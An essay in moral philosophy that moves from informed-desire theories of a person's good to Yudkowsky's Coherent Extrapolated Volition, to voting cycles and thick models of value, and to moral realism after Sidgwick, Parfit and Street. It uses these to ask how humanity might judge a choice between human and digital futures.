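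Rosati's second argument would apply even if such an adviser could exist. According to Norlin (1995), she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. People care about what kind of person to be, and their ideals can conflict with their present motives. If the theory builds the adviser from those motives, why should someone who wants to be different obey him? Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are part of a person's motivational system, so a timid man who admires courage would have an adviser who takes account of both the timidity and the admiration. This seems right, but it does not settle which should take priority.

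The best response to the problem of knowing many lives is to require less of the informed person. Railton notes that we often know how a small change in belief would alter a desire. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change might be a series of small ones if their order makes no difference, but Railton calls this a big "if", and order plainly matters in the case of the first kiss. Lewis's judge has an easier task, because she only needs to imagine the lives accurately, not undergo them. Most choices also involve only a few options. Someone who has lived in both Oslo and Naples may know which suits her better without having tried every other city. Sobel himself came to regard informed-desire theories as the most plausible accounts of well-being available, though he conceded that serious objections remained.

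An adviser who compares civilisations can't manage with that much less knowledge. A single future contains billions of lives or more, and even after learning what each is like, she would still have to decide how to weigh one person's misery against another's joy, which she can't learn from any amount of inside knowledge. Some features of a civilisation, such as how widely it shares power, may not be visible from within any one life. She could sample lives from each world, as a historian does, and that might be enough to rule out a future full of torment. Comparing the human future with the digital one is harder, because she has to keep wanting a family to know what humanity would lose, but may have to stop wanting one to know from the inside what it is like never to have wanted it.

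If she managed the comparison, she might not be able to pass on the result. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self cannot want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want. My informed self can therefore reasonably recommend only what I could rationally want given the information it could reliably convey to me. Lonnie-Plus would have no difficulty, since "you are dehydrated" is easy to understand. An adviser who had enjoyed experiences for which we have no words could say little more than "trust me". People might be rational to trust her if she had a good record on smaller questions, but they would be deferring to her without knowing what they had chosen.

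### How the facts are presented

Brandt asks us to represent the facts vividly, but the same fact can be represented vividly in many ways. Velleman argues that words, pictures and figures can convey the same information and still affect our desires differently. If so, there may be no single answer to what a person would want with full information, because it would depend on the medium.

Suppose that births among biological humans fall slowly for eight centuries and then stop. A chart of the birth rate would show a gentle curve, while a film could show the last old woman in an empty town, setting the table for one. Both would be accurate, but someone who saw only the chart might well reach a different verdict from someone who saw only the film. Survey wording can sway uninformed people, and Velleman's argument implies that the way facts are presented could still sway fully informed ones.

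Brandt's defender might give the person every presentation, but she would have to take them in some order, and the last might influence her more than the first. The defender might instead count only the desires she would have under every fair presentation. That seems safer, but it doesn't settle the cases people argue about most. Railton answers worries about definiteness by saying that people who believe the same things tend to want the same things, so fixing all of A+'s beliefs may also fix his desires. He adds in passing that this holds "at least, given a choice of language", which comes close to granting Velleman's point.

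The problem is worse for large populations. A picture can help an adviser vividly imagine one life but not ten billion, so she has to learn the size of a civilisation from a number and the quality of its lives from examples. Whoever chooses the examples will have some influence over which civilisation she prefers. Sampling them at random would prevent deliberate bias in the choice, but somebody would still have to decide how to present each one.

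### Why improve the judge at all?

David Enoch's objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005) would apply even if a perfectly informed adviser existed and gave consistent advice. Subjectivists can give authority to people's actual desires, which have an obvious connection to the people who have them, but then they must accept bad answers, such as that it would be good for a woman to marry a sweetheart who will make her miserable. Giving authority to idealized desires produces better answers. But Enoch argues that the natural reason for improving her desires is like the reason for repairing a watch. We repair a watch so that it shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch, and improving her desires for the same reason presupposes that what is good for her doesn't depend on her desires.

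A subjectivist might also reply that we should accept the idealized theory because it gives the right results. Enoch answers that many theories could be designed to give the right results, so a theory needs some further rationale. She might instead point out that in everyday life people do inform themselves before deciding what is worth having. Enoch thinks they do so because they implicitly believe in values that exist independently of their desires. He makes one exception, for subjectivists who admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose to replace it with something better. As Sobel observes, several of the best-known defenders of idealization, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, offered their theories as replacements of this kind, which makes Enoch's conclusion weaker than it first appears.

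Sobel also replies more directly. He thinks full information has the same purpose as the controls in a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure that she is equally hungry each time. They don't assume that there is a flavour she ought to prefer. They want her to react to what each ice cream really tastes like. Similarly, full information gives a person what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of an option, so that any desire she has is for the option as it is and not as she falsely imagines it. Accuracy matters, as Enoch says, but the facts she must get right are ordinary facts about the option, and her wanting it can still be what makes it good.

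Sobel also does not accept that actual desires are the subjectivist's natural starting point. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because any desire she formed on their advice would be alien to her. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization are both mistaken, because idealizing can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory.

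Sobel's reply justifies requiring information and imagination of an ideal judge, but not every other trait that philosophers have required. The aim of wanting a thing as it really is explains why a judge should know what the thing is like, but not why she should be impartial or dispassionate, since a biased person can also have a perfect forecast. Firth's conditions of impartiality and dispassion therefore need another defence. A realist can say that partial and passionate people are bad at detecting what is valuable. A subjectivist cannot say this, and may have to admit that she wants an impartial judge because she already cares about impartiality.

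Part of Sobel's rationale still applies when the option is a whole civilisation. An accurate forecast would at least help a critic judge the digital future itself and not the lonely machines she may be picturing. But the comparison with ice cream fails when we ask whose preference should decide. A taster can decide on her own flavour because she is the one who will eat it, and her neighbour can choose another. An adviser on the year 3000 will not live there, and if five perfectly informed advisers prefer five different futures, at most one of them can get the future she prefers.

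## Extending idealized endorsement from one person to humanity

A civilisation that wants informed wishes to guide its future needs a way to combine the advice of advisers who disagree. Lonnie-Plus didn't face this problem because he advised only one person. Before an adviser can speak for humanity, somebody has to decide whose wishes it starts from, whether people reflect alone or together, and what happens when well-informed people still want incompatible things. Learning more about the available futures does not settle any of these questions.

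The best-known answers come from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He asked what goal programmers should give a superintelligence, an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future, if they knew how to give it any goal. He thought they should not write in their own moral principles, because those principles might be wrong and everyone after them would have to live with the mistake. He proposed that the AI instead predict what humanity would want under better conditions and act on the wishes people would agree on, which he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

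### Four ways of improving a wish

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this and gave him box A would follow Fred's decision but not his "volition", because in that sense Fred already wants box B.

If Fred "knew more", he would ask for box B. If he "thought faster", he would also see what follows from facts he already has. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a much simpler method after another week's thought. Brandt's and Railton's theories idealize people in similar ways.

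The clause "were more the people we wished we were" deals with motives that a person disowns. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, his old wish would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Lewis similarly treats the addict who wishes he had no craving. But the result depends on the person's own ideals, so idealizing a man who wished he were more ruthless would presumably make him more ruthless.

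Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together" has no counterpart in theories of one person's good. People acquire many of their values by living and arguing with others, and he does not want the AI to predict what somebody would become alone "in a padded cell". He also hopes that social life makes people kinder.

People's wishes about the process itself count too. If Fred would not want his jealousy consulted, the AI should ignore it, and if humanity would prefer to replace the whole process, the AI should do so.

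### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how difficult such predictions are, including spread and muddle. Spread is how far the predictions scatter. If the AI can predict only a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has a lot of spread. Muddle is conflict within a person's wishes, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't.

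Distance describes how hard the result would be to explain to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible rather than offensive.

Idealized wishes can be clear and widely shared yet still far from what people want now. An online critique, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, could end up entirely blank. The hunter-gatherer might predictably have come to care about that question if he had grown up with computers, but it is odd to say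 that he wants to know the answer. Similarly, everyone alive might come to favour the digital future wholeheartedly after enough reflection, for the sake of experiences that nobody now can understand.

Yudkowsky handles such alien but endorsed outcomes by making the instruction "do this" weaken much faster than "don't do that" as our future selves become more remote from us. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. By the same rule, an endorsement we can't understand would not lead the AI to push humanity towards digital life, though it might lead the AI to stop us from making digital life impossible.

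This is more cautious than Railton's theory, in which A+'s advice counts in full however strange A would find it. It also makes Shemmer's point about advice that nobody could explain a matter of degree. But over a thousand years, pushing humanity toward some futures is hard to distinguish from preventing others. Yudkowsky says that ruling something out takes less agreement when it removes only a small share of the possible futures. A permanent ban on digital minds would remove a vast share of them, and permitting digital minds could end in a world without humans, so neither policy is much like a narrow restriction.

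Two days after writing the essay, he also came to doubt the rule. He decided he had confused a pleasant society for people to live in with a starting procedure meant only to find out what people want. He now thought the rules about a cautious "yes" and a ready "no" belonged mainly to the pleasant society, and could stay in the starting procedure only if they did not make it too hard to move to better rules. Humanity's predicted wishes could therefore remove the protection against alien outcomes.

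### What Yudkowsky has said since

Because of that correction, the essay describes itself as "already obsolete", a remark some readers have taken for a disavowal of the whole idea. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement, still presents CEV as the ideal use of a superintelligence, but only for people who are extremely confident that they can aim one at a very complicated target. He advises against trying it with the first such AI and recommends giving that AI a limited task instead. He and Nate Soares call CEV their "own stab" at the question of whose values an AI should serve in *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also call the question a distraction for now, because nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal, and because treating superintelligence as a prize encourages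 people to race for it.

Yudkowsky has kept the idea, but he never claimed as much for it as admirers and critics sometimes suppose. The 2004 essay says that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would not feel obliged to change his opinions if they conflicted with it. He describes building one as an attempt "not to be a jerk". According to Arbital, a person who asks what is right is asking what her own idealized self would want, which may differ from what other people's idealized selves would want.

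On this view, combining everyone's idealized wishes is a fair way to use power over everyone, but it does not make the resulting future good. CEV therefore comes closer to answering the permission question than the value question. A woman whose idealized self would mourn humanity could accept that the digital future was chosen fairly through CEV and still think it was a bad choice.

### Whose wishes to start from

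CEV starts from the wishes of all living humans and takes everyone else into account only through those wishes. Arbital argues that if people would care about animals after reflection, their idealized wishes will protect animals without giving animals a vote. If including animals directly turned out to be a mistake, it might be impossible to correct. Idealized animals might also want terrible things, such as to rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Similarly, the wishes of a dead person, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can be counted if the living would want that on reflection.

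But this argument would also allow the AI's builders to start from themselves alone, because if they ought to include everyone, their idealized selves would presumably do so. Arbital acknowledges the problem and gives a political answer. Living people, unlike dead people such as Szilard, can withdraw their support or fight for control, and "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary on which they might agree. Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend this boundary as the obvious point for coordination, but say that it is not an ideal.

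A commenter on the Arbital page questions even the political case for equal votes. Other people could propose weighting everyone by present influence, counting all humans who have ever lived, or counting future generations, and none of these options is natural enough to settle the argument. Equal votes would also drastically reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators best placed to obstruct the project. If the aim is to avoid a fight, each party should get enough influence that it has no reason to start one. The commenter is right that keeping the peace and treating people fairly are different aims and can require very different weights.

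Arbital includes small children and uncontacted tribes even though they cannot obstruct anything, partly because they will live in the future that the procedure shapes. But so will people not yet born and any digital minds that are created. Unless lifespans become far longer, both of these groups have more at stake in the year 3000 than anyone alive today.

A good reason not to give future people direct votes is that the decision affects who they will be, so each plan might produce an electorate that approves of it. But this practical difficulty doesn't imply that their wishes should matter only if ours happen to take them into account.

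The difficulty also disappears for artificial minds that already exist and have their own wishes when the procedure begins. Counting only living humans would exclude these minds because of their species. Including them on equal terms is risky if anyone can copy them, because a person could gain votes by making copies.

### Reflecting alone or together

People who grow up together, even in a prediction, can correct one another. A critic of the digital future might talk to someone who longs for it and discover that they had been imagining different things. But the result then depends on who meets whom and who is persuasive. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80% of people were selfish, they might make sure the other 20% grew up selfish too. People in the prediction would then agree only because the majority had made the minority like itself.

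If the AI idealized everyone separately, nobody could be absorbed in this way. Agreement between people who had never influenced each other would also be better evidence of something they share. But some people can't be idealized on their own. Yudkowsky points out that nothing in a six-month-old's psychology aims at becoming an adult human. The expectation that it will become one comes from its genes and its parents. Giving a baby more knowledge and intelligence while consulting only its present mind might produce what he calls a "super-infant". To predict an adult, the AI needs other people's ideas about what babies should become.

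An online discussion titled *CEV* suggests instead combining people's wishes first and then extrapolating the combination, because people's ideals might differ more than their everyday wants, and each step of idealization would then make agreement harder. Yudkowsky expects idealization to make agreement easier, at least where people disagree because some of them have the facts wrong.

Combining people's wishes before idealizing them has a serious drawback. Suppose half the population opposes digital minds only because of a false belief that such minds would be lonely, and the two halves agree to allow very few of them. The AI can correct a person's belief about loneliness, but the compromise contains no beliefs, so the AI would have to go back to the individuals to find out what the compromise should have been.

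### Settling the conflicts that remain

Yudkowsky would let a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so CEV does not decide conflicts by majority vote. He also thinks benevolent wishes have a natural advantage, because enemies' hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

Yet benevolent and well-informed people can still fail to produce a collective ranking. Suppose that after idealization, humanity consists of three equal groups choosing between a human future, a digital future and a mixed future in which both kinds of mind coexist. Humanists love humanity and would rather share the world than see humanity disappear, so they rank the human future first, the mixed one second and the digital one last. Pluralists want as many kinds of life as possible and think the digital future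 offers more of them than the human one, so they rank the mixed future first, the digital one second and the human one last. Maximisers want as many good lives as possible, so they rank the digital future first and the human one second. They rank the mixed future last because they expect ruinous conflict between such unequal kinds of mind. A majority therefore prefers the human future to the mixed one, the mixed future to the digital one, and the digital future to the human one, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking.

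| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanists | Human | Mixed | Digital |
| Pluralists | Mixed | Digital | Human |
| Maximisers | Digital | Human | Mixed |

Humanists and maximisers prefer the human future to the mixed one, so the human future wins that vote by two to one. By the same margin, humanists and pluralists prefer the mixed future to the digital one, and pluralists and maximisers prefer the digital future to the human one. Whichever future humanity chose, two-thirds of its idealized members would have preferred one particular alternative. If humanity held the votes one after another, whoever set the order could determine the winner. If the first vote is between the human and mixed futures and the winner then faces the digital one, the digital future wins, but if the first vote is between the mixed and digital futures, the human future wins.

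A single person can have circular preferences too. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A friend can point out the circle and ask what she wants now that she has noticed it. That remedy isn't available for the three groups, because each group's ranking is consistent and there is no mistake to point out.

Counting the strength of preferences may break the circle. If each group gives its favourite 10 points, its second choice 6 and its last choice 0, all three futures score 16. If the humanists feel twice as strongly as the other groups, their points double, and the human future wins with 26 against 22 for the mixed future and 16 for the digital one. But the AI would need to know that the humanists care twice as much and are not just using bigger numbers. Even if every group had complete information about the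 three futures, there might be no agreed scale for comparing their feelings.

Bargaining is another option. Nick Bostrom devised a "parliamentary model" for uncertainty between moral theories, in which delegates for each theory use their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. Arbital suggests that applying this model to people would let a small minority protect animals if hardly anyone else cared much about being able to harm them.

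Any bargain depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree, and in Bostrom's original version a randomly chosen delegate then gets to dictate. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing how badly this can go. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Counting heaven as 1 and an empty future as 0, the lottery is worth

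0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to everyone else. They would do better to hand over all the world's resources in return for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this rules out a random dictator as the fallback. Better information wouldn't remove the threat, because by hypothesis the 1% would still want hell for others after idealization.

Arbital imagines a worse case, in which 90% of people, however well idealized, would choose a world where they could own and hurt artificial people. As a safeguard, it suggests idealizing the people who contributed to building the AI and letting them accept or reject the result for humanity. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's idealized characters that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

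Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that tampering with CEV to make it come out "right" would defeat its purpose, though he accepted an off switch. The later safeguard stays fairly close to that position, because the contributors can refuse a future but not design one. Arbital defends their veto by saying that fairness does not oblige anyone to run a machine they would regret having built. This plausibly justifies their right to stop. But if the veto is also meant to protect artificial people from a great wrong, it relies on the contributors judging that wrong better than the other 90%, and humanity's combined wishes cannot establish that they do.

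Where people's wishes do not cohere, CEV leaves the matter alone. On Arbital's account, the AI would protect people from extinction, since nearly everyone agrees on that, but would not interfere in their choice of pizza toppings. The three groups might similarly agree to reject a future full of torment, even though they cannot rank the futures they like, and that agreement would be very valuable. But in the original story, declining to intervene in the choice between a human and a digital future would not be neutral, because the digital future would then win by default.

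### Reasons and norms in place of preferences

The three groups' rankings leave out their reasons, which may be the most useful thing to know about a disagreement. Work on giving AI systems human values often leaves out people's reasons too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

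*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing preference rankings with "thick models of value", which also represent why people care about things and how their values and social norms fit together. Someone who puts career before family has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her relatives. Theorists can try to correct her preferences by asking what she would choose with full information, but they can't work out from a ranking what counts as full information. Writing values down in plain language doesn't solve the problem either, since an instruction such as "be helpful" leaves open whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

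A thick model limits what can count as a value without saying which values people should have. It might exclude things people want only as a means, such as wealth, or require a norm to have a real role in a community's life. It might also require evidence that a new value improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission. When honesty and tact conflict, people may find that both are part of a broader value of respect for the person they are talking to, and that this value explains when each should come first.

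One working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method described by Edelman and colleagues in which a language model interviews people about difficult choices, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether the words were kind or supportive, and records those considerations as their values. A survey of preferences would divide people over what to recommend, and a request for written principles might produce slogans.

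Knowing people's reasons could help with the majority cycle. The maximisers rank the mixed future last because it would lead to conflict, and since they are fully informed, they are presumably right about the version on offer. A negotiator who knew this could look for a mixed future with institutions that prevent the conflict. If the maximisers then moved it above the human future, it would beat both rivals by two to one. The negotiator could not tell from the rankings alone which feature to change.

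That works because the maximisers object to something that better institutions might fix. The humanists' love of humanity doesn't depend on a problem that institutions could fix. A broader value, such as respect for conscious life, might include both groups' concerns, but they could not use it to decide what to do if only one kind of mind could survive.

Whoever designs the model also has a good deal of influence. Edelman and colleagues treat "follow Biblical teachings" as an ideological blanket statement. But for a devout participant, following those teachings may be the value itself, and kindness may matter because scripture commands it. An interview that recorded only the kindness would leave out her reason for valuing it, which a thick model is supposed to preserve.

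Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is also still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They hope it will distinguish moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from arbitrary changes in preferences by examining whether a change is an improvement from the point of view of the people who hold the value or of their moral community. But two communities can each regard their own change as an improvement. One might come to see its attachment to biological humanity as a prejudice, while the other might come to see its indifference to humanity's survival as a failure of love. Even if a thick model could record both sets of reasons accurately, the two communities would still need a way to decide which future to build.

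## Judging by value that does not depend on anyone's attitudes

A robust realist would say that the two communities cannot both be right. Either humanity has a special value that digital minds could not replace or it doesn't, and neither community can make its answer true by reflecting and agreeing. Both could be wrong about which future is better if the answer depended on something neither had thought of. Realists see this as an advantage, since it gives people who already agree a reason to keep thinking.

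### The point of view of the universe

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the impartial version of this view its best-known phrase in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Allan Gibbard notes in the *London Review of Books* that Derek Parfit, one of the most influential recent defenders of realism about reasons, considered Sidgwick's book the best ever written on ethics.

Sidgwick held that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to result in one case than in the other. He also held that a rational being must aim at good in general, not only at part of it. He concluded that each of us ought to give another person's good as much weight as our own, except where it is smaller or where we are less able to know or achieve it. Similarly, he thought that a later moment in somebody's life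 does not count for less merely because it is later.

Sidgwick thought a careful person could simply see that these principles were true, as with a mathematical axiom. He did not base them on what anybody wants. An anti-realist who adopted the same principles could not say, as Sidgwick would, that people who reject them have failed to see a truth.

Williams denied that there is any such point of view. Sidgwick's "if I may say so" suggests that he did not mean the phrase literally. It describes how things look to a judge who has set aside her own place in the world, and Williams's real objection is that she would then have no basis for judging anything to be important. Sidgwick also found it as evident as the impartial principles that a person can reasonably put her own happiness first, and he never reconciled the two. He could therefore have been certain that the digital future was better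 without being able to show that someone who would lose by it was unreasonable to resist it.

### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anybody, but beforehand he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He would do so only because he doesn't care about future Tuesdays, not as penance or to toughen himself up. He knows how much the agony will hurt, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar.

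Brandt's therapy has nothing to correct in the man's preference for agony on a Tuesday, because he has missed no fact or inference. Parfit still thinks the preference is irrational, since an agony's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared the man with people who put off an ordeal they will still have to suffer, knowing that the delay will make it worse.

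In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit used the same thought against every theory that bases a person's reasons on her own desires. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, sets out this "Agony Argument", which runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid their own future agony, whatever they now want.
2. If subjectivism is true, somebody whose present desires, even after informed deliberation, give no weight to that agony has no such reason.
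3. So subjectivism is false.

Some subjectivists reject the first premise. Shemmer observes in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* that philosophers mostly agree that a person in agony has a reason to stop it, but disagree about whether she must have a reason beforehand to prevent it. Sharon Street defends Parfit's man in her article "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". On one reading she considers, his preferences change at midnight. His earlier and later selves are then effectively at war, as Richard Yetter Chappell puts it in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The man would look less like someone making a mistake than someone exploiting another person.

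Sobel accepts the first premise and denies the second. Parfit agrees that agony is bad only because the person in it intensely dislikes what she feels. Sobel replies that a subjectivist can count this dislike, and that it is a good attitude to rely on because nobody knows a sensation better than the person having it. For this reply to work, the subjectivist has to allow later attitudes to give people reasons now. Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, therefore describes the argument as a threat to "presentist" theories, which ground present reasons only in present desires.

 

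Sobel's defence works well for people planning their own lives but is harder to extend to how they treat others. Suppose an engineer is designing digital minds that will spend every Tuesday in agony, and she doesn't care. A subjectivist can tell Parfit's man that his own later dislike of the pain gives him a reason to avoid it. To make a similar argument to the engineer, the subjectivist would have to hold that other beings' attitudes can give her reasons, but many subjectivists accept that people have reason to be moral only if they happen to care. A realist can say that the agony itself gives her a reason. This is probably realism's greatest attraction for judging the far future, where the sufferers are nearly always other people.

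In another of Parfit's examples, a man gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit calls this irrational because the man draws an arbitrary line based only on position, but he doesn't call it irrational to care more about one's own community. Someone who cared about suffering that happens before the year 2500 but not about later suffering would draw the same kind of line. Favouring humans over digital minds might be different, because being human is more than a matter of position.

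Parfit thinks that we know such truths by intuition, so deep disagreement about them would be a problem for him. Janaway argues in *Attitudes to suffering* that Nietzsche had a plausible conception of well-being that challenges Parfit's. But a person can believe that suffering contributes to a great life without believing that pointless agony is worth choosing. Nietzsche's disagreement may matter more for whether the best future would contain any suffering.

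### Civilisations that are wrong about themselves

The Agony Argument, if it succeeds, shows only that some things matter whether or not the people making plans care about them. A realist who thinks that contented people can lack most of what matters needs a further view about what is good. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes objective list theories, which hold that certain things are good or bad for us whether or not we want them.

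Imagine ten billion people who live in comfort a thousand years from now. They know the relevant facts, have considered the alternatives and unanimously prefer their quiet lives. They have no close friends, and they stopped doing science once they had answered the questions that interested them. If friendship and discovery make a life better regardless of anyone's attitudes, these people lack much of what makes a life good, although nobody misses it.

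A realist who values only happiness might not object to the missing friendships but still think the civilisation falls far short. Suppose each life contains one unit of happiness, and the same resources could have supported a trillion lives with five units each. The quiet civilisation then has ten billion units out of a possible five trillion, or 0.2%. Its inhabitants would hear no complaints about this. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a sequel to *No Easy Eutopia* published by the research organisation Forethought, people who don't exist can't complain about it.

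The same essay also uses American fertility as an example. If it had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, could therefore regard the shift to small families as an enormous loss. Most people today do not. Under realism, most people could be wrong about this, but it does not follow that the total utilitarian is right.

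A future could also be better than the present even if it would appal us. Its people might feel no more for their own children than for anyone else's, and give up their lives without hesitation when that helps the community. Many of us would find these parents monstrous. By Sidgwick's standard, they might be doing better than we are, and our horror might be due more to our ancestry than to anything wrong with them.

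### Evolution and moral truth

That suspicion is also a problem for realists, because it applies to their own moral beliefs. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, begins with judgements that most people share, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and should help those who have helped us. Creatures with the opposite values would have attacked their offspring and left few descendants. Street thinks natural selection shaped basic tendencies to feel that certain acts are called for, and that these tendencies strongly influenced the moral beliefs people later formed by reflecting. She does not claim that the beliefs themselves are genetically inherited. If we had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, the moral beliefs we reached by reflecting would probably be different too. She acknowledges that this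 history is partly speculative and that her argument depends on its being roughly right.

Street then asks realists how these evolutionary influences are related to the independent moral truth. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by extraordinary luck. Street argues that reflection would not solve the problem, because we can only test some value judgements against others. If evolution has distorted all of them, the judgements we use for testing are distorted too.

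Carlsmith imagines a robot in this position in *The despair of normative realism bot*. Its goal is to follow a ranking of possible worlds that is sealed in an envelope inside Mount Everest, and it treats its own intuitions as evidence of what the ranking is. If it learned that those intuitions came from a process unconnected with the envelope, the ranking could be anything, so the robot would have no more reason to choose a happy future than a universe of torment.

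A realist can say instead that evolution favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. In her explanation, people who felt they should return favours did better because they cooperated, whether or not the feeling was correct, much as a reflex protects a hand from a hot surface. This explanation doesn't need independent moral facts, and it accounts better for the particular values we have. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the tracking hypothesis fail. Others suggest that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics is. Street answers that such a specialised capacity is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen by accident.

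Many realists prefer to reply that evolution never tracked moral truth, but that a third factor connects the two. In David Enoch's version, that factor is survival, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushed our ancestors towards valuing survival and the things that promote it, such as health and cooperation. If survival is good, this explains why their values were roughly correct, even though natural selection was never sensitive to whether they were correct.

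The reply assumes that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs under suspicion. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to show that realists have an answer whether or not a certain normative claim is true. The claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad can illustrate the strategy. If it is true, evolution has given us a fairly good guide, because we tend to value what we enjoy. If it is false, much of what we believe about value is wrong, and a sceptical conclusion is no longer absurd. Realists also object that Street's reasoning would undermine our beliefs about what we have reason to believe. A seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes this response as common.

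The third-factor reply shows that a realist can consistently accept evolution, but it is less useful to someone who doubts her starting values. Philosophers descended from something like ants could assume that only the colony's welfare is good and conclude, by the same reasoning, that evolution had made their beliefs reliable. Even if the reply vindicates our views about pain and children, it is little help in judging experiences that none of our ancestors had, or in deciding whether a trillion lives are better than ten billion.

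Street also attacks realism about pain, which she regards as one of the most tempting cases for realism. If a sensation can be pain without being unwelcome, a drug might make a patient enjoy it, and it is hard to see why he should still want it to stop. If pain has to be unwelcome, its badness seems to depend on an attitude. Parfit can accept that pain has to be unwelcome and still say that being in a state one hates is bad whatever anyone thinks about it, just as realists say that Hitler was depraved because of what he valued, whatever anyone thinks of those values.

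### Would the truth be alien?

If there is a moral truth, people still have to learn it and act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that widespread agreement on the right values is more likely if moral realism is true, because without a moral truth, reflection would leave too many choices open for people to reach the same conclusions. But they also argue that the true morality would probably strike most people as "very weird and even alien". Whether people who learned it would act on it depends on how moral belief is connected with motivation.

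Internalists think that believing an act is wrong necessarily makes a person more averse to it. Suppose resources now spent on human families would in fact do far more good if they went to digital minds. On their view, a father who came to believe this would feel some pull to give up his family's share, so he has a motive to avoid the argument if he suspects where it leads. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with our reluctance to be lectured about giving to charity. Advanced AI advisers might not help, because he could choose one that never questions his starting beliefs, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

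Externalists think that a person can believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. The father could then accept the whole argument and change nothing, like people who think they ought to give to charity but don't. A desire to do whatever is right, whatever that turns out to be, would move him to act on his new belief, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people have a strong desire of this kind. Carlsmith describes two friends who know that no moral facts exist beyond the natural world, but who free a deer from barbed wire because they want it to be free. If they learned that some moral fact counted against freeing it, they might well do it anyway.

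Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparisons are both with charity, and the idea that rich people should help poor ones is familiar. People avoid or ignore it largely because acting on it is expensive. They could fail to learn or heed a familiar but demanding morality in the same way, so the claim that the moral truth would be strange needs separate support.

A realist who answers Street by saying that our basic values are roughly right can't also expect the true morality to be completely unlike them. The argument for expecting this is that hardly any of the possible moralities resemble human preferences, so the true one probably doesn't either. But this treats the true morality as if it were drawn at random, which leads back to the skepticism Street illustrates with her boat. We would have no more reason to think that agony is bad than that it is good.

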